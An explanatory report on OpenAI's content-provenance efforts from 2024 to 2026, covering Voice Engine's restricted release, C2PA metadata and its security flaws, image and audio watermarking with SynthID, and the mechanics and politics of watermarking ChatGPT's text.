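# OpenAI on content provenance: Voice Engine, C2PA, image detection and text watermarking

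## How AI content can be marked, and why OpenAI held back Voice Engine

Provenance is information about where content came from and how someone made or edited it. Generative AI models, which produce pictures, speech and text on request, have made provenance hard to judge by looking or listening. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has worked with three techniques to establish it.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture, sound or text. The issuer can add a cryptographic signature that shows who issued the data and whether anyone has altered it since. Content Credentials, which follow an open standard called C2PA, work this way. The signature is hard to forge, but it is easily lost because a screenshot or file conversion can remove the metadata, as OpenAI conceded in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

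A watermark is a signal placed in the content itself, usually imperceptible to people but readable by a matching detector. It may survive a screenshot, but it carries less information than metadata, and heavy editing can destroy it.

A detection classifier is a model that estimates from the content alone how likely it is to be AI-made, without needing a mark placed in advance. Some edits to the content make the estimate less accurate.

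A detector can flag content from elsewhere (a false positive) or miss content from the model it is meant to detect (a false negative). Its false positive rate is the share of content from elsewhere that it flags, and its detection rate is the share of the model's content that it catches. When little of the content comes from the model, even a low false positive rate can produce more false positives than correct detections. Suppose a platform checks a million recordings, 1,000 of them from the model, using a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. The detector would correctly flag 900 recordings and wrongly flag 9,990.

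OpenAI's main statements on the subject run from March 2024 to October 2026:

- 29 March 2024: it previews Voice Engine, a voice-cloning model, and limits access to it.
- 7 May 2024: it joins the C2PA steering committee and describes a detector for its own images.
- 7 June 2024: it explains how Voice Engine works.
- August 2024: it explains why it has not released a text watermark, and backs California's watermarking bill AB 3211.
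- 19 May 2026: it adopts SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, for images.
- 11 June 2026: OpenAI backs the EU's code of practice on marking AI content.
- 31 July 2026: it extends SynthID to audio.
- 5 October 2026: it announces a text watermark for the EU.

### What Voice Engine does

OpenAI announced Voice Engine in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). The model takes text and a single 15-second recording of a person, and produces speech that closely resembles that person reading the text.

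The June follow-up, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), outlined how the model works. OpenAI trained it on recordings paired with their transcripts, and it learned to predict the most probable sounds a speaker would make for a given text, across different voices, accents and speaking styles. It generates speech by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step until the result closely matches how the speaker in the sample would say the words. OpenAI does not retrain or adjust the model for each new speaker. The developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that the 15-second figure leaves out the large, undocumented quantity of general speech data behind the model.

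OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and began showing it to policymakers in the summer of 2023. In September 2023 the model began to power ChatGPT's Voice Mode, using the voices of professional actors whom OpenAI had chosen in a casting process that started that May. In November 2023 OpenAI added the model to its text-to-speech API, which lets developers use it in their own software. The API offered six preset voices, each made from a 15-second sample of an actor's speech. The public had therefore been hearing Voice Engine for half a year when OpenAI announced it in March 2024. OpenAI held back the ability to supply a sample, so customers could choose a preset voice but could not add a new one.

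A small group of partners had been testing that ability privately since late 2023. Age of Learning, a children's education company, used it for scripted voice-overs and, together with GPT-4, for spoken replies to pupils in real time. HeyGen, which makes video avatars, translated people's speech into other languages while keeping their voice and native accent, so a French speaker's English had a French accent. Dimagi gave community health workers spoken feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Livox, an app for people who cannot speak, offered its users voices that stay the same across languages.

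In the fifth example, doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute, part of the Lifespan health system, restored the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. They used audio from a video the patient had recorded for a school project. Because the model needs only 15 seconds of audio, it can help patients who have old recordings but can no longer make new ones. A stranger could also use it to clone the voice of anyone who has spoken in a video posted online.

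### The conditions OpenAI set

The testing partners agreed to usage policies that forbid impersonating a person or organisation without consent or legal right. They had to obtain explicit and informed consent from the original speaker and to tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated. They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked all Voice Engine audio to trace clips to their origin, and monitored how the partners used the model.

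Most of these safeguards are contractual promises, which a company can enforce when it knows every partner. For any broad release, OpenAI named two additional technical requirements: a voice authentication step to check that the person in the recording knows about the cloning and is taking part in it, and a "no-go voice list" to block any new voice that closely resembles a prominent figure's. Such a list would help against faked politicians, but not against a call to a family that imitates their son's voice, because it covers only prominent people.

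In the post, OpenAI also recommended that banks and others phase out voice-based authentication for accounts and sensitive information, and that governments explore policies to protect people's voices. It called for teaching the public what AI can do, including how it can be used to deceive, and for the industry to speed up work on tracking where audiovisual content comes from. OpenAI presented the preview partly as a warning, and wrote that people should know where the technology was heading "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not".

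The Japan Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had told journalists earlier in March that it planned to offer the tool to as many as 100 developers through an application process. About 10 had it when the post appeared. A spokesperson said the company had scaled back after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creatives. It was an election year, and the Associated Press report, which Fortune published as *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024), mentioned the robocalls that had imitated President Biden's voice in New Hampshire. In June Voice Engine was "not widely available yet". OpenAI then applied the same rule to GPT-4o, a newer model that handles audio directly, and restricted its speech to preset voices.

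### The case for withholding, and the market around it

Some commentators supported OpenAI's decision to hold back Voice Engine. Willison called the company "understandably cautious". GZERO Media's *That robot sounds just like you* listed feared abuses, including disinformation, phone impersonation and breaking banks' voice checks. More than a year after the announcement, BGR still called voice cloning from a 15-second sample an "incredibly scary" thing to release.

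The case for holding back Voice Engine is weaker because OpenAI was never the only supplier of voice cloning. Startups were selling it before March 2024, as the Associated Press pointed out at the time. A year later, the nonprofit Consumer Reports tested how easily a stranger could misuse six of the products. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, found that four of the six companies did not take basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning.

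NBC Miami described the consent checks that the testers found at six companies. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked the user to tick a box saying that the speaker had given permission. Resemble AI required a live recording, which the testers defeated by playing a recording from a computer. Only Descript's check was somewhat effective. It required the speaker to record a specific consent statement, though an impostor could fake this by cloning the voice on another service and having the clone read the statement. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account, according to Thomas Claburn in The Register. ElevenLabs charged a fee to create a voice, Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'* noted, and it had its own block on cloning public figures.

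Anyone OpenAI turned away in 2025 could therefore use at least four other commercial services or open-source software. The researcher who wrote the Consumer Reports study conceded to The Register that free cloning software complicates any system of company safeguards. OpenAI's watermark did not help with this problem because it marked only OpenAI's audio.

Figures on the damage exist, but none isolates voice cloning:

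| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, losses in 2025 | $893 million | All AI-related scams that victims reported |
| FBI, losses of older victims in 2025 | over $7.7 billion | Fraud of every kind, from more than 201,000 victims |
| Deloitte, forecast for 2027 | up to $40 billion a year | US fraud losses that generative AI could enable |

The FBI's AI total comes from the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026), and the figure for older victims comes from the Consumer Federation of America's complaint about Speechify. The $893 million is probably too low as a count of AI scams, because victims can report only the AI they noticed. Letters that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published alongside its announcement cite 2025 research that found people "poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice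 clones". The same letters are the source for the Deloitte forecast, which covers all generative AI and, as a prediction, deserves less weight than the FBI's counts. These numbers don't measure how much fraud OpenAI's decision prevented, but it likely prevented little, because competing services required so little of their users.

The advice in OpenAI's post has held up better than its decision to hold back Voice Engine. Biometric Update reported that by April 2026 criminals had used cloned voices to get past voice-based authentication at businesses. OpenAI had told banks to remove this weakness two years earlier. Its call for policies on voice rights has also found support in Congress, where sponsors from both parties introduced a new version of a bill against unauthorised digital replicas, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues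 Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026).

On 16 April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED with questions that covered the same two conditions OpenAI had set for a broad release. She asked how they make sure that a speaker has consented, whether they require real-time audio, and whether they notice when a user tries to create a "no-go" voice. ElevenLabs replied that it blocks clones of celebrities and public figures and looks for violations with automated and human review, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). The other three did not immediately respond to Axios.

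### Custom voices return in December 2025

OpenAI never put Voice Engine's cloning on general sale under that name. It still limited the new speech models it launched in March 2025 to "artificial, preset voices". OpenAI said in the same announcement, as quoted by Neowin, that it was exploring ways for developers to "bring their own custom voices".

On 15 December 2025, about twenty months after the preview, OpenAI added custom voices for "eligible customers" as part of a release of new audio models, according to its *Changelog* for developers. A week later Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, presented this as broader access and pitched it at companies that want a distinctive brand voice for customer service. OpenAI limited access "to ensure safe use", and interested companies have to go through its sales team.

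OpenAI now uses a technical check to enforce the consent clause it introduced in 2024, according to its developer documentation. A customer uploads two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence confirming that they own the voice and agree to OpenAI making a synthetic model of it. The sentence is available in 16 languages, and the upload fails if the speaker departs from the script. The second recording is the sample to copy, which can last up to 60 seconds, and its voice must match the first. Each organisation can create up to 20 such voices and can use one consent recording for several attempts with the same speaker.

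This is the kind of check that did best in the Consumer Reports test, except that OpenAI also vets the customer. The test predates OpenAI's product. The known way around Descript's version looks possible here too. An impostor could clone the victim's voice on a less strict service, have the clone read OpenAI's published sentence, and upload the recording. The impostor would first have to get past the sales team, which may be a bigger obstacle than the recording requirement.

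OpenAI's consent statement also names neither the speaker nor the company that will use the synthetic voice, whereas Microsoft's equivalent statement for cloned voices includes both. The recording alone therefore does not show that the speaker knew which company would use their voice.

The consent recording meets the first of the two requirements from March 2024, voice authentication. The documentation describes no automatic block on voices that resemble prominent figures. The closest rule applies to a different product, "prompt-to-voice", which OpenAI released to all API customers on 16 October 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Prompt-to-voice makes a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with a mid-range pitch, and needs no recording or consent. Users may not ask it to imitate a named person, a public figure or a fictional character, or to create a child's voice.

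OpenAI gives every API customer invented voices, but lets only customers it has approved copy real people's voices. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lets users clone a voice in its web console from a single clip of up to 120 seconds. Only enterprise customers can create cloned voices through the API.

### Watermarked audio and public checking

OpenAI mentioned Voice Engine's watermark in all three of its spring 2024 posts. *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) described audio watermarking as an invisible signal that "aims to be hard to remove". None of the posts gave a detection rate or a false positive rate for the watermark. They also didn't offer the public a way to read it, and for two years it was useful only to OpenAI.

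On 31 July 2026 OpenAI changed how it marks audio and who can check it. Supported audio from ChatGPT and the API now carries a SynthID watermark. OpenAI's public page for checking images now accepts audio files too, and reports whether it finds the watermark. Developers can run the same check through the API. Clips can be up to 60 seconds long, according to *Content provenance*, OpenAI's API guide to these checks. On its help page about provenance signals, OpenAI recommends clips of 10 to 60 seconds for the best results.

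A positive result means that an OpenAI tool probably processed the audio. It does not identify the user or the prompt, or show how much of the recording is synthetic. A negative result means very little, because the clip may be genuine, or may come from another company's model or an OpenAI model that predates the watermark. The clip may also be too short, or compression, noise or editing may have removed the watermark. OpenAI's images also carry signed metadata, which provides a second way to check their origin, but its audio has only the watermark.

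Other vendors run their own systems. Speechify offers a free checker that recognises only Speechify's audio, needs at least three seconds of clear speech, and comes with the same warning about negative results. A journalist with a clip of unknown origin would have to try each company's tool in turn, and the tools still wouldn't show whether the clip was cloned with open-source software.

The arrangement suits files that circulate online much better than phone calls, where the family-emergency scam takes place. The person who answers has no file to upload, and even if they record the call, the phone line adds compression and noise, which OpenAI says can degrade a watermark. Since 2 November 2026, any organisation on OpenAI's API has been able to place outbound calls with its GPT-Live voice model, so phone lines now carry the company's own synthetic speech too. A bank that wanted to screen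 recorded calls in bulk would run into the quota, because OpenAI grants higher checking limits to newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators, but not for commercial fraud prevention.

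## Signed metadata and the image detector of May 2024

On 7 May 2024, less than six weeks after the Voice Engine preview, OpenAI joined the steering committee of C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It also invited researchers to test a classifier that estimates whether an image came from DALL·E 3, its latest image model at the time.

Microsoft and Adobe founded the coalition in February 2021, with Arm, the BBC, Intel and Truepic among the first members, according to VentureBeat (2024). When OpenAI joined, the committee also included Google, Sony and the advertising group Publicis. C2PA (2024) described OpenAI's role as helping to develop the standard and promoting its adoption. Committee members evidently don't have to use the standard in all their products. Meta was on the committee in March 2026, when its image generator did not seem to be attaching Content Credentials,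 according to *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an audit by Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception.

OpenAI was already using the standard when it joined. Earlier in 2024 it had begun adding Content Credentials to DALL·E 3 images in ChatGPT and the API, and it promised to do the same for Sora, its video model, once that was broadly available.

### How a file carries its history

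OpenAI's example is a pixel-art caterpillar on a leaf, which a user then edits so that the caterpillar wears a Santa hat. OpenAI added the example to the post in August 2024, after it had given ChatGPT users a way to edit DALL·E 3 images. The record builds up in five steps:

1. When DALL·E makes the caterpillar, OpenAI's software writes statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. They name the tool and list what it did, such as converting the image to another format.
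2. The software computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes if the image data change. The hash binds the statements to this picture, so nobody can move them to a different one unnoticed.
3. It then writes a claim that refers to the assertions, and signs the claim with a private key that OpenAI keeps secret. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which travels inside the file along with a certificate linking the key to OpenAI.
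4. When the user adds the hat, the software writes and signs a new manifest for the edited image. This one refers back to the manifest of the original caterpillar.
5. A reader opens the file in a validator, a program that recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks up whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. If everything matches, the validator displays the history, including the hat.

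In a footnote, OpenAI called this "an encrypted attestation", which is a little misleading because anyone can read the record. A valid signature also doesn't make the statements in the record true. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), points out that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer.

### What happens to the label on social media

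OpenAI said that people can remove this metadata but "cannot easily fake or alter" it. Tests have confirmed that the metadata is easy to lose.

The best-known test is The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that its credentials included the words "Issued by OpenAI", and posted it to eight large platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, which was labeled "Altered or synthetic content", with no mention of AI, and was in the video's description, where people had to click to find it. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which together own four of the best-known platforms, had seats on C2PA's steering committee at the time.

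Asked about the results, C2PA's chair, Andrew Jenks, said that users must have access to information about how content was made and that the industry had to keep developing its methods. Some videos lacked credentials before they reached any platform. The Post found that the version of Sora for software developers added none. In The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a reporter found that Sora's download button preserved the credentials but saving the same video through the browser did not.

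Platforms' labelling has improved since then, and they have labelled OpenAI's content more often than most other AI content. For its first audit in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. In the second audit in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

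The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explained why the results varied so much. It maintains an older, unsigned metadata field that can also declare an image AI-made. Meta's generator used that field, while OpenAI and Google used C2PA. Instagram appeared to read only the IPTC field and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest read both, but could not interpret Google's more complex C2PA records. So a platform could fail to label an image whose metadata was intact because it could not read the metadata in the form the generator wrote it.

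These audits counted labels, so they did not show that the platforms had stopped stripping credentials. A platform can read the metadata on upload, show its own label and still remove the metadata from the file it serves. If someone downloads that file and posts it elsewhere, the next platform will have no metadata to read.

### How hard the credentials are to forge

Besides a strong signature, the second claim requires C2PA to decide which certificates to trust, issuers to cancel any that an attacker has misused, and validators to detect the cancellation. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined these processes in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* and concluded that C2PA does not yet meet its own security goals. The team came from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the firm Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency. They criticized how C2PA's specifications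 use the underlying cryptography, not the cryptography itself.

The clearest case from Golaszewski and colleagues involves a Nikon camera. Adam Horshack, a contributor to the site Nikon Rumors, showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be used to sign an AI image as if it were a photograph. Nikon then revoked every C2PA certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues tested the image with two C2PA-certified validators. Adobe's validator showed the signature as valid, the other showed it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

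The team found other faults:

- An attacker can replace the timestamp that shows when someone signed a file, and validators display the new date without a warning.
- The standard lets a signer leave some parts of a file out of the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left out the GPS location, so the researchers could change where a photo was taken and a validator showed the false place.
- An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.
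- C2PA certifies products largely on the basis of what their makers report, without inspecting the code.

They advised against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because an online check can reveal to a certificate's issuer that someone is looking at the certificate. It allowed exclusions from the hash so that people could remove their location later. Golaszewski and colleagues accept both aims but say there are better ways to meet them. For example, validators could download a list of revoked certificates, which reveals less than an online query, but the specification forbids this.

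C2PA (2025) defends its preference for established technologies over new ones, including the type of certificate that secures websites. In its security guidance, C2PA also contradicts the Arizona result, maintaining that validators can check a manifest indefinitely, even after the certificate behind it has expired. The design relies on a trusted timestamp to prove that the manifest was signed while the certificate was valid. But the timestamp is optional, and if an attacker can swap it, it proves much less than C2PA needs it to, so the critics have the stronger case on this point.

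People close to C2PA had already conceded part of the argument. Jenks co-wrote the Microsoft report, which appeared in January 2026, three months before the criticism. In it, Young and colleagues wrote that an ordinary offline camera cannot support high-confidence results without secure hardware, and that certificates must reflect how secure the signing device is. Version 2.3 of the specification, released the same month, introduced security levels for certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues credit that version with adopting some of their suggestions, but say that version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their concerns.

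OpenAI's images are less exposed to the Nikon problem than photographs are, because OpenAI signs them on its own servers, while a camera signs photographs in its owner's hands. "Cannot easily fake" is therefore a fair description of OpenAI's signature, as long as OpenAI protects its key. If the key leaked, the weak revocation checks would matter as much for OpenAI as they did for Nikon.

### The DALL·E 3 classifier

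OpenAI's classifier gave a yes-or-no prediction of whether DALL·E 3 had made an image. It examined the picture itself, so it could still be used after a platform had stripped the metadata. OpenAI did not release the tool to the public, but research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits could apply for access until 31 July 2024. OpenAI promised decisions by the end of August.

In OpenAI's internal tests, an early version of the classifier caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.5% of images that were not AI-made. OpenAI also wrote that the classifier "does not trigger for non-AI generated images", which is inconsistent with the false-positive rate it reported. Compression, cropping and changes in colour saturation had little effect, but some other modifications made the classifier less accurate. It was much worse at telling DALL·E 3 images from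 those of other AI models, and flagged 5–10% of the latter.

What a flag is worth again depends on the mix. Suppose a newsroom runs 10,000 images through the classifier:

| Source | Images | Flagged as DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 100 | 98 |
| Other AI models | 1,000 | 50–100 |
| Not AI-made | 8,900 | up to about 45 |

If the classifier wrongly flags the full 45, the newsroom has between 193 and 243 flagged images, of which only 40–51% are from DALL·E 3. The flags are more informative if the newsroom only wants to know whether an image is AI-made, since roughly four-fifths of the flagged images are. The unflagged images include 900 to 950 from other AI models. The classifier was right not to flag these, but a hurried editor might take them for photographs.

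All of these rates come from OpenAI. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) called the early results "rather fragile under certain transformations", but based this on what OpenAI had published rather than a separate test. The paper is from Google DeepMind, a competitor with its own product. In 2026, OpenAI said it had learned from the research preview but gave no figures from the outside testers.

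Gowal and colleagues made the more basic objection that even a classifier that reliably recognised AI images would usually not establish where an image came from. They also expected classification to get harder as generators improve. They proposed marking images when they are made instead. OpenAI had tried a simple version of this with DALL·E 2, which put a row of coloured squares in the corner of its images, though users were allowed to remove it. In October 2025, Gowal and colleagues noted that OpenAI had announced an invisible watermark for DALL·E 3 but still had not released it.

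### SynthID and the public checker

On 19 May 2026 OpenAI announced that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the API would carry Google's SynthID watermark alongside their Content Credentials. It had also passed C2PA's conformance programme, which it said would give platforms a trusted way to read its metadata and pass it on. Given how C2PA certifies products, passing is better evidence of compatibility than of security, and it doesn't force platforms to keep the metadata.

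SynthID consists of two neural networks that Google trains together. The encoder, *f*, takes a finished image *x* and makes tiny changes to its pixels. The decoder, *g*, examines an image and returns +1 if it finds the watermark and −1 if it doesn't. In training, both marked and unmarked images go through random everyday changes, τ, such as resizing or compression. The aim is to

minimise E[ ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1) ], subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε.

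Here E is the average over images and changes, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises missed watermarks and the second penalises false positives. The condition at the end keeps the watermark invisible by limiting *d*, the visible difference between the marked image and the original, to at most ε. A higher ε would make the watermark more robust but easier to see. The encoder works on finished images from any model, so another company can use it without changing its generator.

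Google tested the watermark variant it offers to partners on 10,000 photographs, using 30 kinds of everyday change and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The decoder detected 99.98% of the marked images when the strength of each change was random, and 99.72% when every change was at its harshest. The best of the other watermarks in the test scored 90.62% and 83.37%. Google was testing its own product, and OpenAI published no such figures for its images, but the results are probably a reasonable guide to how well the watermark survives ordinary use.

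At those rates, if OpenAI had marked all 100 of its images, the decoder would flag practically all of them and about 10 of the other 9,900, so about 91% of the newsroom's flags would be correct. This assumes that the checker can tell OpenAI's SynthID marks from Google's. Most of the improvement comes from flagging fewer images from other AI models, which may resemble OpenAI's in style but don't contain its watermark.

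Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security against deliberate attack is impossible and that they tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. Young and colleagues expect that sophisticated attackers can remove even the best invisible watermarks. Fact-checkers at the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) have seen SynthID miss a Google-made image after it was substantially altered, according to an EBU guide (2026), and websites already advertise watermark removal tools.

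OpenAI uses both methods because they fail in different circumstances. A screenshot of the caterpillar would lose the metadata, including the record of the hat, but the watermark would probably still link the picture to OpenAI. Heavy editing can damage the watermark, but an editing program that supports C2PA will record the edits in a new signed manifest.

Young and colleagues recommend making lost manifests recoverable with a watermark that contains an identifier, which a validator can use to look up a stored copy. The NSA's *Content Credentials*, an information sheet written with allied agencies, describes a similar method that adds a fingerprint, a code computed from the image that helps find a match in a database. In its announcement, OpenAI presented SynthID only as a second sign of origin and did not mention retrieving lost credentials.

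OpenAI also opened a public web page where anyone can upload an image and check it for both signals. The page searches for marks that OpenAI added in advance, whereas the classifier analyzes what the picture looks like. If the page finds no marks, the result is inconclusive, which is sensible because a missing mark proves as little for images as it does for audio. But this means the page can't help identify images without marks, which are the ones OpenAI built the classifier for.

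The EBU notes that the tool recognises content that OpenAI's products generated or modified, so a real photograph retouched in ChatGPT could also test positive. Young and colleagues warn that people can exploit this kind of confusion to discredit authentic pictures, and recommend that checkers show which part of an image has changed.

Indicator welcomed the move as a step towards common standards, though one that came after AI images had flooded the internet. Despite the shared watermark, OpenAI's and Google's checking tools each recognised only their own company's content, according to the EBU's guide from the summer of 2026. OpenAI's tool could not check video, so journalists were uploading stills from suspected Sora clips instead.

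In August 2026, as new laws in California and the EU began to require detection tools, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS checked whether thirteen companies, including OpenAI, offered them. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the other six, only one company's tool recognised every test image from its own generator, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*.

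## Watermarking ChatGPT's text: held back in 2024, introduced in the EU in 2026

Text copied out of ChatGPT has no file to hold signed metadata and no pixels to adjust, so a watermark for it has to lie in the choice of words. In the autumn of 2022, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, devised what he believes was the first watermark for language models. His colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested it. Aaronson never wrote the scheme up as a paper, but he tells its history in a 2026 blog post, *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*.

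### How Aaronson's scheme works

A language model writes in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. At every step it gives each possible next token a probability, then normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson replaced the random draw with a rule that uses a secret key and the last few tokens to compute a number *r_i* between 0 and 1 for each candidate token *i*. These numbers look random, but anyone with the key can recompute them. The model then picks the token with the largest *r_i*^(1/*p_i*), where *p_i* is the token's probability.

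| Candidate | Probability *p* | Number from the key *r* | *r*^(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Second token | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Third token | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.59 |

The third token wins here, although it had the lowest probability. The exponent lowers the scores of unlikely tokens more, so that across all possible keys the three tokens win 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, as they would in an ordinary random draw. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes the rule as a race in which each token covers a distance of −ln *r* at speed *p*. In the example, the finishing times are 1.02, 1.19 and 0.53, so the third token finishes first.

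The detector needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. It recomputes *r* for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1−*r*). A token with *r* = 0.9 adds 2.30, and one with *r* = 0.6 adds 0.92. In text written without the key, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each token adds 1 on average. Watermarked text scores higher because the watermark tends to select tokens with a high *r*.

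The increase is larger when the chosen token had a lower probability. A token with a probability of 0.2 adds 2.28 on average, one with a probability of 0.5 adds 1.5, and one with a probability of 1 adds 1, the same as unmarked text. If every token in a 100-token passage came from a choice like the one in the table, the total would average 178, compared with 100 for unmarked text, give or take about 10.

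In real text, the model rarely has that much freedom. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the only right continuation is "Mathematica". Entropy measures how much freedom the model has in choosing the next token, and when it is close to zero, the key has almost no effect on the choice. Formulas and factual statements therefore carry little signal, and short passages give the detector little signal to add up. Aaronson expects most code to have plenty of entropy, because programmers can name variables as they like and write *a+b* or *b+a*, while Anthropic expects a weaker watermark in code than in some other kinds of text.

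### Why OpenAI held it back

According to AI in Arabia, OpenAI had already tried to detect AI text without a watermark, using a classifier that it withdrew in 2023 because of low accuracy. The watermark was more promising, but OpenAI didn't release it. In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the watermark and its detector had been ready for about a year and that the company was divided over them. According to The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, releasing them seemed responsible but could hurt the business, because some ChatGPT users had said they would use the product less. Aaronson likewise writes that OpenAI's leadership worried mostly about customers who would dislike the idea and leave for a competitor that didn't watermark.

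OpenAI gave different reasons on 4 August 2024, in an update to its May post on C2PA that didn't mention losing customers. It called its method "highly accurate" but gave no figure, and said it was still considering the watermark while it researched alternatives. BTW Media reported that a spokesperson described this as a "deliberate approach".

OpenAI's main technical objection was that people could easily remove the watermark by rewording the text with another model, translating it, or asking ChatGPT to put a symbol between every two words and then deleting the symbols. The last method works because the key's numbers depend on the preceding tokens, which included the symbols when the model chose each word. Once they are deleted, the detector computes different numbers, and the total falls back towards that of unmarked text. Aaronson concedes all of this and adds that theoretical work suggests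 no text watermark can be foolproof. But the objection only applies to people who try to evade detection. Many users paste an answer unchanged, and OpenAI was already attaching metadata to its images even though a screenshot could remove it.

OpenAI also feared that a watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to help them write because English isn't their first language. It cited its own research but published no results. The watermark is no more likely to flag a non-native speaker's own prose than anyone else's, because the key's numbers don't depend on writing style. The risk is to people who used the model for a purpose most readers would accept. If a student drafts an essay in Portuguese and has ChatGPT translate it, the model chooses every word of the translation, and the detector can't distinguish it from an essay written from a one-line prompt. Light proofreading is less of a problem.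 Anthropic says that translations by its model Claude carry a watermark, but that a few corrected words may be too little text for it to be detected. The concern is real, but it has more to do with how schools and employers treat a positive result than with the watermark itself.

The last objection was that even a low false positive rate produces many false positives across a large volume of text. This is true of any detector, including the image classifier, but whoever runs the watermark detector can choose its rate. In the 100-token example, a threshold of 150 would wrongly flag fewer than one unmarked passage in 10,000 and still catch about 99% of the marked ones. Ordinary prose has less entropy than that example, so the detector would need a longer passage to match those rates. The risk of false positives is therefore a poor reason to leave long texts unmarked, though it is a good reason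 not to test short ones.

OpenAI was still in the early stages of exploring signed metadata, which it hoped might do better because a signature produces "no false positives". But the metadata is lost when someone copies the text into an email or an essay, so the method would miss most of the cases that worry teachers. According to *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, the EU's code of practice on marking AI content later stated that free text can't carry metadata as an image file can, which makes a watermark almost the only option.

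OpenAI's published objections all still applied when it introduced a text watermark in October 2026. But by then EU law required AI companies to mark their text, so customers in Europe who disliked watermarks could no longer avoid them by switching to a competitor that followed the law. This makes Aaronson's commercial explanation for the delay more convincing than OpenAI's technical one.

### textGrain and its entropy budget

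OpenAI announced the new watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which described text watermarking and detection as early technologies "with significant limitations". The accompanying technical report, *textGrain: Entropy-Calibrated Watermarking for Language Model Text*, has nine authors, led by Xiang Li of the University of Pennsylvania. Its corresponding author, the statistician Weijie Su, joined OpenAI in 2026 after he and Li had spent years outside OpenAI working out how best to detect Aaronson's scheme.

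textGrain addresses a weakness in that scheme. Aaronson's rule preserves the model's probabilities on average over all keys, but a company uses one key for a long time. With the key and the preceding text fixed, the rule always picks the same token, so the same prompt produces the same answer word for word. That is a real loss for anyone who wants several different drafts, or who generates many answers and keeps the best.

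Li and his co-authors therefore set an entropy budget, β, the share of the model's entropy that the key may use up. At β = 0, the model samples normally and leaves no signal. A higher β makes the signal stronger and the answers less varied. The budget limits the average entropy used up across all keys, so a particular key can use up more or less entropy at a particular word.

机器之心 retells the report's example, in which the text so far is "The morning was" and the model is considering six words:

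1. The key and the preceding tokens sort the words into random groups. "Warm" and "calm" have a combined probability of 0.40, "cold" and "sunny" 0.35, and "mild" and "bright" 0.25.
2. The software builds a table with a row for each group and several equally likely columns. Costs generated from the key determine which groups each column favours. A method called optimal transport fills in the table so that the columns average out to the original probabilities and the entropy loss stays within the budget.
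3. The key selects one column, which changes the group probabilities to 0.04, 0.69 and 0.27.
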